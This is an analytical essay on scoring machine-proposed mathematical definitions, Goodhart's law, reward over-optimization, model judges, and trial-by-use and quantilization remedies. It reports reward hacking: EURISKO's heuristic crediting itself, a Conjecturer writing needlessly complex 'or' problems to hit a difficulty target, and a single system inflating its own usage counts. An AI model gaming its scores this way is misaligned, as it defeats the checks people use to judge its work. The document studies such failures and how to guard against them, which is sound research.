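The best evolved measures had a milder problem. They rated equality too highly, so the program filled its theory with redundant or empty statements. Equality is valuable early on because many useful definitions need it, but a program that keeps returning to it produces little that is new. Equality was also important to AM, and it ranks near the top of Mathlib by usage count. Being useful almost everywhere in all three cases doesn't make it a good place to look for the next discovery.

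With the evolved measures, the program also found few of the listed conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues think this is because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to build a definition. In the finite field, adding three copies of any element gives zero. The program found the operation of adding three copies of an element, but never conjectured that the result is always zero. When it reached the primes in number theory, its theory had usually grown so large that it seldom did anything valuable with them.

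### Good concepts that are not on the list

A deeper limitation of FERMAT's reward is that it gives a good concept that isn't on the list the same score as a worthless one. For example, if HR's developers had rewarded it only for sequences already in the encyclopedia, it would have received no reward for the 14 new sequences it found.

An unlisted concept can still help if it leads to something on the list. If it doesn't, working on it uses up part of the 60 seconds and lowers the total reward. The search will therefore tend to discard a measure that sends the program towards new mathematics, however good that mathematics is.

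The list can also miss a concept it was meant to include, because a program can define the same concept in different ways. For example, it can define even numbers as those that 2 divides or as those that are double some number. Tsoukalas and colleagues listed several versions of some concepts so that the program would get credit for any of them. But they couldn't anticipate every version, and with several versions of a concept on the list, 24 finds may represent fewer than 24 ideas.

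A longer list would reduce these problems but not remove them, because nobody can list a concept before someone has thought of it. Lists of human selections, such as those Gangloff used, have the same limitation. In his work on AM, Lenat noted that people can judge whether a new concept is worthwhile only in hindsight.

Rediscovery is still a reasonable first test. A program that can't find primes when it starts from multiplication is unlikely to find anything better, and the list gives a quick, objective score. But success on the list is only indirect evidence about new concepts, and that evidence weakens as developers fit the measure more closely to the list.

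### Whether current models introduce definitions

AM, HR and FERMAT make definitions because their designers gave them rules for doing so. A language model can write a definition at any point, but recent evidence suggests that models working on research problems rarely do.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all of them, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those Sol left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unresolved after that. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples.

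Of the 410 responses, 340 (83%) introduced no new definition, 43 introduced one, and 27 introduced more than one. Even among the proposed proofs and counterexamples, 100 of the 125 introduced none. The models stated and proved intermediate results much more often, with a median of between five and eight per unresolved response, depending on the model.

The instructions may have discouraged definitions. The first model's prompt included "Do not invent definitions", which was probably meant to stop it from making up false ones. The later prompts left this out, yet the share of responses with no new definition rose from 78% for the first model to 86% for the second and 90% for the third. The later models worked on harder conjectures and could read the earlier attempts, so the rise doesn't show that stronger models introduce fewer definitions.

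The task also gave the models little reason to introduce definitions. Each conjecture came with the definitions needed to state it, and a new definition is often worth introducing only if many later theorems use it. Jenne and colleagues don't report how many definitions mathematicians introduce when they settle similar conjectures, so we can't tell whether 83% is unusually high.

Other researchers have tested whether a model can handle a concept that is missing from its training. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every problem that contained the number zero or had zero as its answer. The models still saw the digit 0 in answers such as 10. The researchers then tested them on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

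None of the models, including two with about a billion parameters, learned to solve these problems without examples. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems involved zero, a model first trained on ordinary English text solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Models without the English training needed roughly twice as many examples to do equally well, even though the researchers had removed numerals and mathematical symbols from the English text.

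The models may have had trouble with 0 mainly because it is at the end of the range of digits, not because it represents nothing. When Zeng and colleagues left out other digits instead, the models did best with those in the middle of the range. Of the digits other than 0, they had the most trouble with 9. In base 8, where the highest digit is 7, they had the most trouble with 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that the models may be able to fill a gap between familiar digits but not extend the range.

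These models are tiny compared with current ones, and they had to give each answer without working through intermediate steps. The test also supplied the symbol and checked only whether answers were correct, so a model could have passed without being able to define zero. Nobody can repeat the experiment by asking an existing frontier model about zero, because its training data contains many examples. The researchers would have to train a new model without those examples or choose a concept that nobody had yet written about.

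## Why selecting for a high score weakens the score

When optimizing a flawed score, EURISKO produced a heuristic that credited itself, and FERMAT produced runs that filled up with convoluted concepts. These failures had different causes, so they need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

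### The four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for chance errors that raise the score. Suppose a judge rates ten thousand definitions, and chance makes each rating a little too high or too low. The definition with the top rating is probably good, but its rating is probably also too high. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

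Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score leads to cases unlike those in which the score worked. Mathematicians have often gained by making definitions more general, so a developer might decide to reward generality. But the most general definition, "a thing is anything equal to itself", applies to everything and leads to no worthwhile theorem. Suppose that a definition of generality g has a value of g − g²/20. If g is between 0 and 2 for all existing definitions, value looks almost proportional to generality. A program that maximizes g may reach 20, where the value is zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this mechanism to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

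Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score without changing what normally produces it. A fruitful definition leads mathematicians to prove many theorems about it, so a high theorem count is usually a good sign. Someone who adds a hundred trivial variants of one theorem raises the count without making the definition more fruitful. Sometimes the score and the value share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are both longer and better because they are more informative. Someone who pads an answer makes it longer without adding information.

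Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Similarly, if a model judge gives high ratings to definitions that mention famous theorems, a proposer rewarded for high ratings will learn to mention famous theorems. It can do this without understanding anything, just as EURISKO's heuristic exploited its scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats deliberate manipulation as unlikely in the models of 2022, but warns that its findings might not hold for models capable of it.

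### The best of a million

We can calculate how much regressional Goodhart costs in a simple case. Let the score of a definition be

S = V + N,

where V is its value and N is noise. Assume that V and N are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A definition chosen at random then has an expected value of 0.

The scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.9, so the top score averages about 1.41 × 4.9, or 6.9. Value and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a definition's expected value is half its score. The top-scoring definition therefore has an expected value of about 3.4. The best definition in the pool has a value of about 4.9, but it usually doesn't get the top score.

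| Candidates | Top score | Expected value of the top scorer | Best value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the pool grows, the top score overstates the winner's value by more, but the winner still gets better. Its value is always about 71% of the best available, matching the correlation of 0.71 between score and value. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 30%.

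The score predicts value less well among the top candidates. Its correlation with value is 0.30 within the top 1% of scores and 0.22 within the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, for normal distributions, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as the cutoff rises.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes' theorem to correct for the noise. In the example, halving every score corrects the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. If the noise has a variance of 3 instead of 1, we should divide the score by 4. A definition that scores 6 on the noisier test then has an expected value of 1.5, less than the 2 we expect from a definition that scores 4 on the less noisy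 test.

### Noise with heavy tails

Very large errors almost never happen under a bell curve. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so enormous values occasionally occur.

Suppose value is still standard normal, but the chance that the noise exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. This noise varies less than before, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and the correlation between score and value over the whole pool rises from 0.71 to 0.76. But the top score in a million is now typically about 113. No definition has a value near that, so almost all of the score must be noise. The expected value of the top-scoring definition is about 0.04, hardly better than a random choice.

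In this example, definitions with moderately high scores are better than those with the highest. The expected value is about 1.4 for a definition that scores 4, but only about 0.8 for one that scores 6. Someone could still use the score by picking definitions that score about 4, but only if they knew how the noise behaved. If they knew only that the correlation was 0.76, they would pick the definition that scored 113.

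Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. As we raise the score needed to qualify, the average value of the qualifying candidates returns to the average of the whole pool, under these assumptions:

- Value and error are independent, and the score is their sum.
- Value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
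- The tail of the value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t, where t is the score needed to qualify.

But they also prove that the average value of the qualifying candidates grows without limit as the qualifying score rises, if the error is independent of value and has a thin enough tail, and value has no upper limit.

How well a score works under strict selection depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the case where both follow power laws, such as 1/x³. If value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among the top scorers approaches 1, so the score works best where selection is strictest. If error has the heavier tail, this correlation becomes negative.

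Heavy-tailed errors also weaken the penalty that chatbot developers use to keep a model close to its original behaviour. If one output in a thousand gets a score of a million through an error, the average score rises by about 1,000, even if the other 999 outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors a model can reach any average score this way while the penalty stays as small as we like.

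Thin-tailed errors do not ensure that a high score means a high value if the errors depend on value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal. The score is exact for definitions with a value below −1 or above 1, but it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre definitions in between. A score of 10 could come from a definition with a value of 10, but the chance of such a value is less than one in 10²². The score is far more likely to come from a mediocre definition with an error of 9 or more, which happens a few times in a million. The expected value at a score of 10 is therefore only about 0.6, and it stays below 1 however high the score goes.

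### Usage counts and citations

Usage and citation counts are both very skewed, with a few items far ahead of the rest. But this doesn't show whether the errors have heavy tails, because each count combines value and error.

The counts may be skewed because a few concepts, such as the real numbers, are thousands of times as fruitful as an ordinary definition. In that case, the highest counts are the most trustworthy. The skew could also come from errors in measuring fruitfulness, as with Lean's machinery for numerals, or with papers that attract citations because they already have many. Both explanations are probably partly right.

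The errors may also multiply value instead of adding to it. If a famous author triples the citations of any definition, good or bad, then

count = value × luck,

and the logarithm of the count is the logarithm of the value plus the logarithm of the luck. If both logarithms follow bell curves, we are back in the harmless case, even though the counts themselves are extremely skewed. With equal spread in the two logarithms, a definition with 10,000 times the typical count would probably have about 100 times the typical value. So a skewed count can be a good guide even at the top.

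To find out which case applies, someone would have to measure the value of some definitions independently of the count, for example by testing whether they help people solve problems the count doesn't cover. The sample would need many definitions with extremely high counts, because the tails depend on rare cases. Gangloff's test of usage against Mathlib's lists of main definitions doesn't show which case applies, since its result averages over definitions with all sorts of counts. The researcher would also have to check whether the errors are larger for bad definitions than for good ones, and repeat the study on machine-written definitions before applying the result to them.

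Capping the count at, say, 100 uses would remove the heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a score causes problems when the true value is heavy-tailed. With that cap, the definition of a group would score no higher than a moderately useful definition.

Kwa and colleagues studied language models' scores more directly by examining two reward models, which score text for use in training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found only small gains in score. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that training too hard against such models lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think quality falls because the errors in the scores depend on quality, as in their counterexample.

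### When one system does everything

Everything so far assumes that the candidates can't affect their own scores. That assumption fails when the same AI system writes a definition, proves theorems with it and reviews the result. The system can raise the usage count by writing more theorems, which is causal Goodhart. If training rewards the system for a high count, it will learn to do this.

The review also adds less information than it seems to. Suppose two reviewers score a million definitions, and each reviewer's scores contain independent standard normal noise. Averaging the two scores raises the winner's expected value from 3.4, with one reviewer, to about 4.0. If the reviewers are copies of one model and make exactly the same errors, the average is no better than a single score. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reviewers are about as good as two independent ones.

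Feedback can also make the errors more extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows. They scored 100,000 versions of the program with a measure that underestimated this shift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the version that was best for the user. The same could happen with definitions if a system keeps building on its own early choices, since each new theorem makes the same definition more convenient to use again.

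### A measured case in formal mathematics

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports over-optimization in a system that writes its own mathematics problems. One copy of a language model, the Conjecturer, wrote theorem statements in Lean, and another copy, the Solver, tried to prove them. To help the Solver with a fixed set of 3,323 problems, the Conjecturer wrote a related and supposedly simpler problem for each one the Solver hadn't solved yet.

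The Solver made eight attempts at each new problem. The Conjecturer received no reward if all eight failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, its reward was higher the less often the Solver succeeded. This reward is a sensible proxy for how useful a problem is as an exercise, since people also learn most from problems they can only just solve.

When the Conjecturer was rewarded only for meeting the difficulty target, it learned to write artificially complicated problems. The share whose conclusion was a list of alternatives joined by "or" rose to over 80%, and the conclusions became very long. These problems met the target but didn't help the Solver with the original set. Lean checked every proof, so mathematical errors didn't cause the failure.

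Bailey and colleagues prevented it by adding a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored how closely each new problem was related to its target and how cleanly it was stated. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a problem needed to score well on both. The share of "or" problems then stayed close to that of the original set, and the fitted limit on how many problems the system could eventually solve was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

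The Guide could supply the missing judgment even though it was a copy of the same model, because it did not change as the Conjecturer trained and it compared each problem with a target that the Conjecturer hadn't chosen. Its instructions also contained human judgment, because the researchers had read the problems from an earlier run and told the Guide to penalize the flaws they found. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same tendency towards needless complexity with a measure that rewards variety in the generated theorems.

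A score can also fail because of what it leaves out. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model to answer legal questions using a score based on citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. The model hadn't necessarily learned to avoid answering, because its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, which may have cut off the final line.

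### Proof checking and endless trivia

A perfect proof checker would reject every false theorem, but Li, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Flood and Harvest* that it doesn't help to identify which truths are worth keeping. To illustrate this, they wrote a short program that produced and verified an equation that involves π, e, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function but amounts only to 1 + 1 = 2.

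The model has three nested sets. The largest contains all valid statements, the valuable statements are an unknown subset of it, and the literature contains a fraction α of the valuable ones. An adversary reveals the literature one statement at a time. After each one, a generator produces a new statement, which may be false, valid but trivial, or valuable. The generator can use a checker to test whether any statement is valid.

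The checker gives the same answers whichever valid mathematical statements are the valuable ones, so the generator can learn which are valuable only from examples in the literature. The checker is still useful because it lets a generator cover everything valuable without ever stating a falsehood, which is impossible in general without a checker.

The main theorem gives the price of finding valuable mathematics that isn't in the literature. For a particular family of cases, the largest share of the valuable statements that a generator can be sure of producing is

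- α/2 if it may produce only finitely many trivial statements
- 1 − α/2 if it may produce infinitely many.

If the literature contains a third of what is valuable, these shares are one sixth and five sixths.

An example from the proof by Li, Han and colleagues shows why. Let the valid statements be the whole numbers, and suppose the literature lists only every third even number. These may be the only valuable numbers, or all even numbers may be valuable and the literature incomplete. If the literature is incomplete, a generator that stops trying the other even numbers will miss two thirds of the valuable ones. If the literature is complete, a generator that keeps trying them will produce trivia forever. The generator can be sure of stating only half the numbers in the literature before the adversary reveals them, which accounts for the α/2.

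The trivia can become as rare as we like, but the generator can never stop trying things outside the safe set. In the construction that Li, Han and colleagues use, it does so only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 1,000 times in the first million rounds.

The theorem describes the worst case over an infinite run, and it treats value as a fixed but unknown set. Some kinds of mathematics are easier. Li, Han and colleagues also consider a case like place notation, where the valuable statements are those that some system of powers makes short. If the possible systems are nested in the right way, a single well-chosen example rules out the narrower ones, and a generator that is eventually shown every valuable statement need not produce any trivia. Examples of valid but worthless statements, which a checker never provides, would also help. This is a reason to record the definitions that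 people tried and rejected, which libraries such as Mathlib mostly discard.

*Flood and Harvest* is about statements in general, but the problem is if anything worse for definitions, because almost any well-formed definition passes a checker. A generator that explores widely also produces more candidates, which someone then has to choose among using an imperfect score.

### When optimizing a score is harmless or helpful

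Selecting on an imperfect score is often much better than not selecting. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that if the error is independent of value and light-tailed, one can optimize the score as hard as possible. In the bell-curve example, the highest-scoring of a million candidates has an expected value of 3.4, compared with 0 for a random choice.

The score is even more useful as a filter before a real test. Suppose we receive ten thousand definitions and have time to test fifty, and a test reveals a definition's true value. Adopting the top scorer without testing would give us a value of 2.7. If we test fifty chosen at random, the best will have a value of about 2.2. If we test the fifty with the highest scores, the best will have a value of about 3.7, close to the 3.9 of the best definition in the whole pool. Testing a modest number of high scorers therefore removes most of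 the loss from regressional Goodhart.

Optimization can also help when the developer adds checks for shortcuts to a high score. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas. They trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then trained an idea generator to score well on that reward model. Before each idea was scored, another model rewrote it in neutral language so that persuasive wording wouldn't raise its score. A quality judge also deducted points for faults such as repackaging old work or presenting hoped-for results as established.

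The raters then compared new ideas without knowing which model had written them. One of the language-model raters, GPT-5.6 Terra, preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of the untrained version in 60 of 76 comparisons. The two doctoral researchers preferred their own generators' ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Their combined result, 36 of 60, is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would give at least 36 heads in 60 tosses about 8% of the time.

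Gu and colleagues also trained versions with one part missing. Terra preferred the full version's ideas to those of each reduced version, by these margins:

| Part removed | Full version preferred | Reduced version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 | 7 |
| Reward model trained on Terra's ratings | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

Removing the quality judge did the most damage, so the learned taste score was a useful target only when combined with other checks. But the raters judged how much they liked each idea, and nobody carried the ideas out. The experiment shows that a generator can be trained on someone's taste without losing that person's approval, which is easier than producing fruitful ideas.

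It is hard to know in advance how far to optimize a score. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point at which further optimization becomes harmful without a mathematical description of how the score differs from the goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimization. With definitions, we can at least look for that point while optimizing, by testing some candidates from each level of the ranking and checking whether the higher-scoring ones are still better.

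## Scoring a definition when an AI proposes it

Usage was the best guide to Mathlib's main definitions, but a new definition has no uses yet. As soon as an AI system proposes one, a tester can check that it is well formed, measure how much it shortens existing proofs, and ask a model judge to rate it. The tester can also give the definition to people or programs that have problems to solve. That takes far more work than a rating, so it is useful to know how good the ratings are.

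### Model judges

Gangloff's model judged definitions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.549. Similar tests have been run on newer models, using research proposals. Both tasks require the judge to predict how useful something will be before anyone has used it.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

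At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. After the discussions, a researcher's strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences.

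The models' agreement scores on the 92 pairs ranged from 41% to 60%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. Chance can easily move a score by five points on a sample this size, so even 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. No other frontier model did clearly better than guessing, not even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

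Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they resemble a choice between rival definitions of one concept more closely than the other 74 do.

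Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, a fault that can be detected by asking in both orders. Giving the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Judging by their explanations, the models often used the examples to infer which techniques particular researchers liked.

The labels have weaknesses too. The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four to discuss it. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about what would work, and 21% to different views of what matters.

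Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared model judges with far more human ratings. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. No model judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale.

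The judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this in the experts' ratings. A developer who used one model to propose definitions and another to judge them could easily mistake such a preference for an improvement in the definitions.

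These judges are no longer the strongest available. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' preferences beat the leading judges by up to 27% and predicted preferences better than reviewers agreed with each other. But the scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own work as more feasible and more probable, so a judge trained on those ratings will probably favour familiar definitions.

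### Ratings before and after the work

Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would be only as good as the experts' forecasts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such forecasts by having people carry out the ideas. The study randomly assigned 43 ideas about language processing, 19 from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 43 researchers within the topics each researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Expert reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

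The table compares these scores with those that other experts had given the written ideas, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Quality | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every quality before they were carried out and lower on all of them afterward. There were so few ideas that the final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically clear.

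Si and colleagues also found that an idea's early scores mostly correlated only weakly with its later ones. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later. The model that wrote them is now old, and a current one might well propose better ideas. But the early scores came from human experts, so a better imitation of human experts wouldn't have made those scores more accurate.

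Some judges learn from citations instead of ratings, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers collect citations, and the models did badly. Even a better score would have been hard to interpret, because *TastyBench* treats the citation rate as a probably flawed proxy.

### A trial by use

Instead of asking whether a definition looks useful, a tester can try it on problems. A trial could go as follows:

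1. Before any proposals come in, someone other than the proposer chooses a set of problems and keeps them secret. These are the held-out goals.
2. A prover, which may be a program or a person, attempts every problem with the definition and without it, on the same budget each time.
3. The tester subtracts the length of the definition from the prover's budget.
4. The tester runs the same problems with rival definitions, and with dummies that are well formed but arbitrary, like "blip".
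5. A different prover repeats the whole trial.
6. The proposer never sees the scores.

Counting a definition's length against the prover's token limit avoids having to decide how many extra solved problems justify an extra line of text. If the prover may read and write 100,000 tokens per problem and the definition takes up 4,000, the prover has 96,000 left for the proof.

Most of those 4,000 tokens would be lemmas, because a definition is of little use without some basic facts about it. This lets a proposer attach powerful lemmas to a dull definition and take credit for what the lemmas do. But a proper definition is eliminable, so the tester can rewrite every lemma in the old vocabulary and repeat the test. Any advantage the original version has over the rewritten one comes from having the concept.

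Here are some invented results for 200 problems:

| What the prover receives | Solved by prover A | Solved by prover B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60 | 90 |
| A dummy definition | 58 | 91 |
| The lemmas in the old vocabulary | 69 | 100 |
| A rival definition | 71 | 97 |
| The proposed definition | 80 | 101 |

Prover A solves 20 more problems with the definition than with nothing new. Suppose it solves 26 problems only with the definition and 6 only without it. If the definition made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur less than once in 3,000 trials. But the lemmas account for 9 of the 20 extra problems, so the concept itself accounts for about 11.

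Prover B gains 11 problems, and 10 of them come from the lemmas alone. A tester should therefore keep the lemmas and be cautious about the definition. The definition seems to help a weaker prover, and perhaps a student, but a stronger prover solves nearly as many problems without it.

One dummy isn't enough to show how much scores vary by luck. If twenty dummies solved between 52 and 67 problems each, a proposal that solved 66 might be no better than a dummy.

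Hiding the scores from the proposer matters even when the problems are secret. Suppose the number of solved problems varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4. A proposer that submits 1,000 equally useless variants and sees every score can expect the best one to beat the average by about 13 problems. Picking the winner from many honest proposals inflates its score in the same way, so the winner should be tested on a second set of problems that wasn't used to score any proposal.

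Testing every proposal would take too many proof attempts. Testing one definition and its rewritten lemmas on 200 problems with two provers takes 800 attempts, so ten thousand proposals would take eight million, while fifty would take 40,000. A score that is quicker to compute can choose the fifty, as long as the tester also includes some proposals chosen at random to find out what that score misses.

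A trial like this is biased towards old concepts. The prover has practised with the existing vocabulary for years, or has read millions of pages of it, but has never seen the new term. The small models that Zeng and colleagues tested could not use zero until they had seen examples. Practice problems would help but would take more work. The tester can also use only problems that people already think to pose. A definition gets no credit for the new questions it leads people to ask, so a trial of Peano's vector spaces in 1888 might have missed most of their value.

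Researchers have tried some of these steps on research ideas and experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight fixed research problems. Each model designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the result. All the models had the same computing and time limits, and the tasks are unpublished. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Evidently a model can be good at choosing the next experiment when it sees the results of the last one, even though models are poor at choosing between proposals on paper.

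Si and colleagues tested random assignment, blind review and the rule against improving an idea while carrying it out. They didn't equalize effort, since the researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea. Neither study tested definitions. Penalizing length, running dummies and rewriting the lemmas are only proposals, and we won't know whether they work until someone tries them on definitions with a known record. That test is hard to run because a current model already knows the famous definitions and can use them even in the runs that are supposed to exclude them.

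### When there is no prover

A definition of "knowledge" or "deception" seldom leads to theorems, so a philosopher who wants to test one by using it needs something other than a theorem prover.

One substitute is to give the definition to several people who can't confer, ask them to classify the same cases, and count how often they agree. This catches vagueness, but a definition can be precise and useless. If we define a promise as deceptive when it contains an even number of words, anyone who counts the words correctly will agree about every case. Agreement between language models is even weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistake.

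Low agreement can also mislead. Many of the disagreements in TASTE came from different expectations about the world or different values, and no rewording would have removed those. A good definition of "harm" may leave people just as divided about which policies are harmful, while making clear that they disagree about the facts.

Another substitute is how well the definition handles cases that other people choose after the proposer has fixed the wording. Many philosophers once accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, and that definition works well in ordinary cases. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases where it fails. Someone who looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago may have a justified true belief about the time, but few people would say she knows it. Testing the definition only on familiar cases would not have revealed this problem.

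Zhong and colleagues used time similarly in *IdeaTaste*, giving models a snapshot of the literature frozen at 2025 and comparing their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. For definitions, the tester could collect puzzles published in journals over the following year. But later cases mostly test whether a definition matches people's existing judgments, and a fruitful definition sometimes overrules those. Carnap's *piscis* would have failed such a test because it excludes whales, which people used to call fish. A count of wrong verdicts would also ignore the decades of work philosophers did on what was missing from the failed definition of knowledge.

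A third possibility is to have people write arguments about a fixed question, with and without the definition, and ask experts to rate them. Researchers already use such ratings to test models. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it included a dataset of expert-rated conceptual arguments among its five tasks. The raters would have to be blind to which arguments used the definition, so someone would first need to rewrite each argument in the old vocabulary. Even then, an argument can impress an expert and fail later, as the AI research ideas did.

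When a science uses a philosophical concept, researchers can give a definition of that concept a harder test, such as predicting which training runs will end in reward hacking.

### Selecting less hard

If the only available score is poor, a developer can at least avoid relying on it too heavily, though each way of doing this gives up some good definitions.

Stopping early means comparing fewer candidates, or ending training before higher scores stop going with higher value. When the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of value, stopping early only makes the result worse, because a larger pool gives a better winner. When the errors don't meet those conditions, stopping early can prevent a disaster, but the developer has to know when to stop. Regular trials by use can help find that point, though they become another target if the developer keeps adjusting the system until it passes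 them.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of candidates instead of taking the top one, a method she called quantilization. Suppose ten of 10,000 definitions get very high scores through some trick. Taking the top scorer would almost certainly select one of the ten. A random pick from the top 100 has at most a 10% chance of selecting one, and a random pick from the top 500 has at most a 2% chance. Any one candidate is at most 1/q times as likely to be picked from the top fraction q as from the whole pool, so the chance of a bad pick rises by at most the same factor, however the tricks work.

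We can compare the expected value of the chosen definition under the two kinds of noise from the previous section, with a pool of 10,000:

| Noise in the score | Take the top scorer | Pick at random from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Heavy tail | 0.2 | 0.7 |

So quantilization helps when enormous errors occur and gives worse results when they don't. Its guarantee also requires that the pool come from a system that nobody has trained on the score. If training has already taught the proposer to use the trick in 30% of its definitions, all 100 definitions in the top 1% may be fakes, and picking from them guarantees nothing.

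Combining proxies works best if they fail in different ways. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 proposals are useful, and that each of four tests passes 80% of the useful ones and 20% of the rest. A single test passes 80 useful definitions and 1,980 useless ones. If the tests err independently and a definition must pass all four, about 41 useful and 16 useless definitions get through.

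That greatly improves quality, but it loses more than half of the useful definitions. Those lost would mainly be unusual ones, such as the Legendre symbol, which would fail a test that requires a definition to have few cases. If all four tests miss the same flaws, as similarly trained language models may, the number of useless definitions that pass could be much closer to 1,980 than to 16.

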